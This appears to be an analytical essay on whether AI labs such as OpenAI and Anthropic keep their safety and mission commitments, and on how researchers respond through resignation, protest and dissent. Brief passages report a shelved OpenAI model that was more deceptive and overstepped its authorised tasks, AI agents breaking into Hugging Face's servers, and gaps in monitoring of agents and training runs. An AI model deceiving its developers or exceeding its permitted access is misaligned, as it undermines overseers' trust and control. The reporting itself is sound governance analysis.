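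The reports don't establish that OpenAI intended to break the pledge when it made it. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost its only powerful advocate. That suggests neglect after an internal fight. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, which looks worse for OpenAI.

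The failure became public after only about ten months, even though OpenAI had given its staff strong reasons to stay quiet. People who left had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, was embarrassed by it and had never enforced it. Whatever its purpose, an agreement like this lowers q and would help a lab that wanted to pretend.

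OpenAI's other major promise was that a non-profit would control the company. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. One of them, Todor Markov, called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping "idealistic talent" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

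Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. He thought Altman had lied about the exit agreements and inferred that the charter was insincere. That is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but a lie about the exit agreements would not prove that the charter was insincere. The brief is better evidence that the mission attracted people than that OpenAI never meant it.

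OpenAI replied that "Our nonprofit isn’t going anywhere", that its mission would stay the same, and that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped a plan to end the non-profit's control. The conversion went ahead later that year with the non-profit still choosing the board, so OpenAI kept its promise in a weaker form, and regulators influenced that outcome.

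### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That promise would likely have appealed strongly to researchers who worried about catastrophe.

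On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm requirements with public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. It also adds reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases.

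Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, but slower laboratory trials were inconclusive, and more powerful models had come out before the trials ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

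An executive said more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument, because a pause by the most careful lab could leave the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause unilaterally is useful only if the lab keeps it when others don't pause. Anthropic did learn after 2023 how slowly governments would respond and how much it would now lose by pausing.

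Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, went further. According to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She complained that the policy had always neglected ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors, in favour of distant catastrophes.

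The policy did some good while it lasted. Anthropic says it led the company to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Those filters cost money to build and run. The promise to pause, however, was conditional, so it required nothing of Anthropic until the condition was met. Anthropic had whatever recruiting benefit the promise brought for almost two and a half years, then withdrew the promise before it had to pause.

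Applicants who expect this will give less weight to promises that become expensive to keep only later. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and it issued three more revisions by the end of May 2026.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

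The signers had very different reasons to object. Nate Soares heads an institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Igor Babuschkin co-founded a competing lab, xAI. Researchers are more likely to listen to another signer, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. The statement contains no evidence that anyone joined Anthropic because of claims that turned out to be false.

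In September, after a researcher resigned over safety, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Later, on the day of the listing, Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

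He also compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He told CNBC that Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90 and spend the rest of its advantage on safety (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). If that is accurate, Anthropic is giving up most of its possible speed, so c is very large. But outsiders can't see how fast it could have gone, and even by his account it is moving faster than before.

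### Deception, drift and changes of mind

A lab can break a promise because it never meant to keep it, gradually stopped trying, or honestly concluded that the promise was a mistake. A researcher who took lower pay for the mission loses the same thing in each case, but the reason matters to anyone deciding whether to believe the lab's next promise.

A broken promise is deliberate deception only if the lab meant to break it when making it, and outsiders can rarely see that intention. OpenAI's early openness is the closest case, because Sutskever wrote in an email that sharing everything would help recruitment, though he also had a safety reason for sharing less later. There is no comparable evidence of a plan to back out of the Superalignment pledge or Anthropic's policy.

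Examples of labs drifting from their missions are easier to find. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually reversed these policies and began seeking defence partnerships. They probably faced the same temptation as military customers became more interested, and each reversal probably made the next less embarrassing. It is unlikely that all four had secretly planned this. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024, according to ArcaMax.

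A lab can drift from its mission without anyone being dishonest. In the model, a lab with a fixed D and a rising c starts out better off delivering the mission and ends up better off pretending to, and its managers may find good arguments for each step. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, points out that Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it was becoming too commercial. Almost six years later, he took his own company public.

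If a lab revises its commitments honestly, some of the revisions should cost it money. If it makes many revisions and every one makes its business easier, it is probably not responding to evidence. Anthropic's February revision was mixed by this standard. It added risk reports and outside reviews, which are new burdens but much lighter than a pause. Anthropic did announce and explain the change before reaching the levels where the old rules would have been hardest to follow, so staff who disagreed could at least find out and leave. That was harder for OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose members learned of the company's priorities gradually, as it refused their requests.

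### Acts that would be expensive to fake

Since promises are easy to make, researchers might pay more attention to costly signals, meaning acts that a lab without the commitment would lose too much by copying. Researchers learn very little from even an expensive act if a purely commercial lab would have done the same thing.

OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, along with claims that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

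The delay cost OpenAI sales at a time of fierce competition, but only about a month's worth, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A lab with no interest in safety might also have held the model back, since businesses don't want to buy an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, though holding back a model that was dangerous but pleasant to use would have been stronger evidence of commitment to safety.

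Letting in outside evaluators is a better signal, even though it costs less. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, the non-profit that measures AI abilities, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. The following month, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

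Evaluators hurt a dishonest lab more than an honest one because they raise the chance of exposure. In the model, with d at 0.9, raising that chance, q, from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the value of pretending from 6.9 times D to 3.6 times D, while a lab that delivers the mission loses nothing.

Evaluators can also find things that a lab would prefer to hide. METR reported in October that OpenAI's system for watching its own AI agents had several gaps, and that when the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a major stage of training. OpenAI now monitors these runs for all its most capable models.

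Still, evaluators see only what their agreements cover, and a report about a model's behaviour may not reveal that managers are refusing a safety team's requests for chips. Both labs may also have wanted to get ahead of regulation. California, New York and the European Union had already started to require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists earlier tests by METR and by the British and American governments, so outside testing wasn't new to the company.

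Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest of these acts to explain as ordinary business. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can drive away defence contractors as well as the Pentagon. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

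A lab that cared only about money would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, since its competitors were looking for defence work. It might have refused if it expected the publicity to win over customers and researchers, but refusing would have been a large risk because the government could do it a lot of harm. Anthropic also kept fighting in court after the consequences were clear, which is harder to dismiss as a miscalculation.

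But the refusal was narrow. Anthropic was seeking defence partnerships too, and Landymore cites reports that the military used Claude to select targets in Iran and that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency with cyberwarfare against China. The dispute would do little to reassure a researcher who opposes all military work. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic would pause a dangerous model, because staying at the frontier is worth far more to the company than even a large government contract.

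## What researchers do when they think the mission has been dropped

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that disappointed members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving, usually in the hope that someone will listen. A researcher who thinks a lab has dropped its mission can resign, argue with the managers, or keep working and trust the managers' judgment.

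Hirschman thought complaints worked best when the person complaining could credibly leave. But if leaving is very easy, people don't bother to complain, and the first to go are often those who care most. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who minded most about poor service, and were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses.

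Leaving an organisation also offers less protection when its actions affect everyone. A researcher who fears that a lab will cause a catastrophe is no safer after resigning, so they always have a reason to stay a little longer and try to prevent it. Hirschman thought officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government for this sort of reason, and that staying made their opposition ineffective. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the man would say, so they could listen to him and then continue the war.

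### What it costs to leave

The most obvious cost of resigning is unvested equity. In the earlier example, a four-year Anthropic grant rose from $2 million to about $37 million by the listing. A researcher who resigned after 18 months would have kept three-eighths of it and forfeited shares worth about $23 million at the listing price. The loss grows with the share price, so it is largest at a lab that is doing very well commercially and may be most tempted to drop its promises.

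A rival lab can make up for this penalty with a grant of its own, but a non-profit can't, so the penalty falls mainly on researchers who leave the industry.

Researchers who leave are also still bound by confidentiality terms. They can say that a lab is careless, but they often can't describe the meeting or test result that convinced them, which makes their warnings sound vague. They lose access to unreleased models and any say in how the lab uses them. They also have few other labs to move to, and those who think every lab is reckless would have to give up frontier research.

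These barriers are lower for the most sought-after people. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the pay war of 2025 gave top researchers enormous leverage over their employers, along with favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post their opinions online. High pay can therefore keep researchers quiet if much of it has yet to vest, or give them the means to speak if they already own most of it.

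### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, after he and the other founders of Anthropic had come to think OpenAI was too commercial and not concerned enough with safety. He had given up on what Hirschman calls voice, which means trying to change an organization from within. In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who have their own should go and carry it out.

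OpenAI made no obvious concession to the researchers who left in 2020 and 2021. It kept selling access to its models and released ChatGPT in late 2022, by which time several of its strongest advocates of caution worked for a competitor. Their departure may have done more for safety by giving later dissenters somewhere else to work than by changing OpenAI. But it also led to another well-funded lab competing with OpenAI, so it is still hard to say whether leaving made AI development safer.

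### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff made their strongest threat to leave in support of Sam Altman. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company fired him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he had voted to fire Altman.

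The protest helped put Altman back in charge within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Before the firing, OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale would not have happened if the company had collapsed, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

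The 700 signatures don't show that employees chose money over the mission. The board barely explained why it fired Altman and never said he had endangered anyone. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of undermining the mission and quoted them as having said that destroying the company could be consistent with it. Some may also have signed because nearly everyone else had. Microsoft's promise to match their pay made threatening to leave less of a financial risk, though many reportedly did not want to work there.

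Still, the board had a legal duty to the mission, and the staff defeated the board. Paying staff in shares gives them a strong reason to protect the lab's value, and they can end up using the threat to quit against anyone who might slow the lab down.

### Leike and the safety staff of 2024

Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team for Anthropic in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for a long time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

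When OpenAI closed Leike's team, it moved some of the work to other teams and soon set up a board safety committee, though Altman initially sat on it. Lawfare therefore went too far in treating the closure as a sign that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. But OpenAI plainly didn't respond to Leike by giving his former colleagues the computing power he had asked for.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, gave the only available count of departures by type of work. By his count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that those who left hadn't coordinated and were just "individually giving up".

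OpenAI lost about a third of all its recruits within two years, so several of these people would probably have left anyway. Kokotajlo had himself resigned over safety, and his count doesn't break the departures down by reason. Some people may have left for better offers. Whatever the reasons, the loss of nearly half shows how quickly a lab can lose this kind of expertise.

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who led the team studying how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, left that October. Brundage said he wanted to publish with fewer constraints and be more independent. OpenAI disbanded his team as well.

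### The exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements that let OpenAI take back the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that departing staff weren't allowed to mention the agreement and could also lose their vested shares if they refused to sign it.

Kokotajlo had refused to accept OpenAI's exit terms, even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. That makes his objection to the company much harder to dismiss than most. An ordinary leaver would otherwise have lost perhaps a year or two of unvested shares, but the terms also put at risk all the equity they had already earned there.

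OpenAI withdrew the terms within about a week. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. It had also set lower limits on share sales for former staff than for current staff, but promised the following month to treat both groups alike.

The change was quick and real, and the threat of employees leaving helps explain it. Every current employee would leave one day, so the terms threatened their shares too, including those of people with no interest in safety. OpenAI also lost very little by dropping the terms, much less than it would have by granting a request for a fifth of its chips.

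### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, let staff criticise the company openly, and not punish people who go public after other methods have failed.

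The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. They evidently thought that voice was risky, even with the exit terms gone.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and it published a policy on raising concerns that October. California went further in September 2025 with a law that protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The letter helped draw attention to the idea, though lawmakers had been considering whistleblower protections before it appeared. Such a law makes it less risky to object without resigning, but it covers reports of serious danger and does little for someone who merely thinks the lab has become too commercial.

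### Protest inside the labs in 2026

By 2026, researchers were dissenting much more openly. Curi described a small group of elite researchers who publicly challenged executives and influenced company policy. More than 1,000 people backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed other letters at tense moments between the labs and the government. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon.

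OpenAI employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI investor, who has money at stake, told Axios that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. This is almost exactly Hirschman's point about voice backed by the possibility of exit.

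But OpenAI's spokesperson said its policies ultimately depended on what the company was seeing in its own technology. Other sources told Axios that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Staff pressure may have affected when OpenAI changed its position, or only how enthusiastically it changed.

The argument became personal over political spending by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network opposed candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI, including Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who defended the right of states to regulate AI safety.

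Some of Brockman's employees donated to the other side. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an investigation for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found that OpenAI's biggest staff donors had backed Bores and groups supporting him. Anthropic's staff gave in line with their own chief executive. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) give further totals.

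| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $50 million |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, which wants tighter safety rules | Over $215,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First, which supports AI safety candidates | $1 million |
| Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Public First's super PAC | Over $2 million |

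Donations are better evidence than survey answers because the donors spent their own money and the law made their names public. But these seven donors are weak evidence about OpenAI's staff as a whole, since they make up fewer than one in 500 of its employees. Two of them gave Guardrails Alliance $205,000, and the other five probably gave it about $10,000 between them. Leading the Future spent $6 million against Bores, who lost.

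*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, showed staff a draft statement on political advocacy on 1 June. In the published version, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs itself and that donations by its employees, including Brockman, were personal.

At the end of September, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as calling the matter "so much of a distraction". His employees had cost the network about 60 times as much as they had given to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. But its backers had already announced more than $100 million, and in late October it was still spending millions to elect opponents of regulation, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he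 funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026).

### OpenAI's dismissals and David Robinson

On 1 October 2026, the day after news of Brockman's decision broke, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. OpenAI told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work".

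The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR as an outside evaluator after the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

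OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it gave no details that would let outsiders judge. Labs do need to protect secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them like anyone else. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, reasonably complained that everything depended on what kind of information was involved, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported.

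Whoever was right, the three warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That would seriously hurt outside evaluators too, because they depend on staff willing to tell them where to look. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, though it may well have intended to do so anyway.

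Two days after the dismissals, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the company's current policy on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases.

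Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than its rules. The company releases products, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and he thought the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable. OpenAI answered that it continued to improve its safety measures, which doesn't really address his objection, because he expected improvements after each failure.

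After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, mostly because the company had hired so quickly. The fast hiring also means that few people there can remember what the company promised in 2022.

His exit was the latest of many. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI keeps losing its safety leaders, listing Leike, Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health. It also noted that another safety-related team was closed in February 2026. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave, and that several former colleagues had already gone to Anthropic.

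### Leaving Anthropic

Anthropic has much less turnover, but some of its researchers have also left over the mission. In February 2026, the head of its safeguards research team, Mrinank Sharma, resigned with a letter saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he hoped to study poetry. The full passage about values appears in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, a hostile blog post that criticizes such letters, with some justification, for rarely giving specifics. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) lists his resignation among several that month, including that of Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who objected to the company's plans for advertising.

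Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026, then resigned on 8 September and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He accused both of racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026).

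Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. If his contract had the usual one-year cliff, he left with no Anthropic shares. That loss would be a reason to take his resignation seriously, although he may have kept shares from his time at OpenAI.

After the researcher resigned, senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, put the risk of AI killing everyone over the next decade at more than 10%, according to AFP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

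A lab whose staff can say this and keep their jobs is unusually tolerant of dissent. It could also resemble Johnson's government, where everyone knew the critics' views and nobody had to act on them. For someone like Hubinger, the case for staying is consequentialist, because if the risk is that high, the worst place to be might be somewhere with no influence over it.

Shaya Zarkesh came to doubt that reasoning. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left around August 2026. He explained why in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), published a week after the listing. He still thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

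He traces the problem to those beliefs. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then the world benefits when Anthropic stays ahead. Any safety measure that might make it fall behind therefore has a moral downside as well as a commercial one, and compromises become easier to justify. Zarkesh says the company was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to believe it should push ahead. He was disturbed by how much justification a decision needed if it might make Anthropic lose its position.

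Zarkesh's argument explains well how a lab could drift from its mission without anyone lying. It also suggests that hiring for commitment to the mission may not prevent drift, because the most devoted staff have the strongest reasons to want their lab to win. But Anthropic's reasoning could also be correct. If its rivals are more careless, giving up the lead might make the world more dangerous, and Zarkesh doesn't show whether they are.

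Zarkesh also gave up money. If he had a standard four-year grant, he forfeited a little over half of it, though the part he kept was probably worth a lot by the time he wrote.

### The people who don't write letters

Public resignations are an unrepresentative sample of departures. Researchers who leave in alarm have more reason to write about it than those who leave for a bigger salary, but some alarmed researchers say nothing because of confidentiality terms or because they want to work in the industry again.

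Zeki's figures implied that OpenAI was losing about 21% of its researchers and engineers a year. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 such people would lose about 210. If five of them published warnings, readers would hear from about 2% of those who left and might think they knew why the rest had left. No lab or outside researcher seems to have published a count of departures by reason. Exit interviews might provide one, but they stay inside the company.

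Money also affects who ends up in the sample. After Robinson's essay, some commenters quoted by 爱范儿 wanted a rule requiring anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed out. They suspected that people develop these objections once they have enough money to support their families for generations.

Disclosure is a good idea, but the suspicion proves less than it seems to. A rich researcher may have held the same opinion for years before being able to afford to act on it. If so, public resignations will increase as more of the labs' generous pay vests, and the increase would be weak evidence that the labs had become more careless.

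### Whether leaving disciplines a lab

Labs have mostly changed course in response to people who still worked there. OpenAI's board gave in to staff who threatened to leave, its managers withdrew exit terms that threatened current employees, and Brockman dropped a donation that his colleagues disliked. The resignations of 2020, Leike's departure and the Anthropic resignations of 2026 received a lot of news coverage but led to no comparable reversal.

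A large lab can afford to lose some researchers. Suppose replacing one costs $20 million, including lost time. Anthropic takes in about $96 million a day, so that is about five hours' revenue. Fifty such departures would cost $1 billion, or about ten days' revenue. A lab would accept that if the alternative was delaying an important model by a month. It would have more reason to give way if those leaving included the few people who can run a large training run, or if hundreds threatened to leave at once.

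The people most likely to resign over safety often do the work that matters least to the lab's product sales. Managers who have lost interest in long-term safety research won't worry much about losing a long-term safety researcher. They would worry more if the people who train the models threatened to leave, and Coxon's resignation is unusual because it came from that group.

Resignations can still raise a lab's costs later by warning recruits. A researcher choosing between labs can learn more from Leike's complaint about chips than from any mission statement. But OpenAI grew about fivefold in the two years after late 2023, so the warnings didn't stop it from hiring. They may have changed whom it hired, which would be harder to see and possibly worse.

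Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would object to a reckless release, and 100 of them resign when one happens. The objectors' share falls from 20% to 11%. If the lab then hires 100 people who know what happened and join anyway, and only five of them would object, the share ends up at 10.5%. Managers will face about half as much resistance the next time they break a promise, and they will have learned that they can survive the bad press.

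Departures do less damage when researchers go somewhere useful. Leike could continue his research at Anthropic, and people who move to an evaluator or a government may be able to constrain every lab, including the one they left. But researchers who leave the lab with the strongest safety reputation have nowhere safer to do the same job. For most researchers who still have allies inside, an organised threat to leave is probably a better way to discipline a lab than leaving one at a time. The threat works only if they are willing to leave, and leaving costs them more as their shares gain value.
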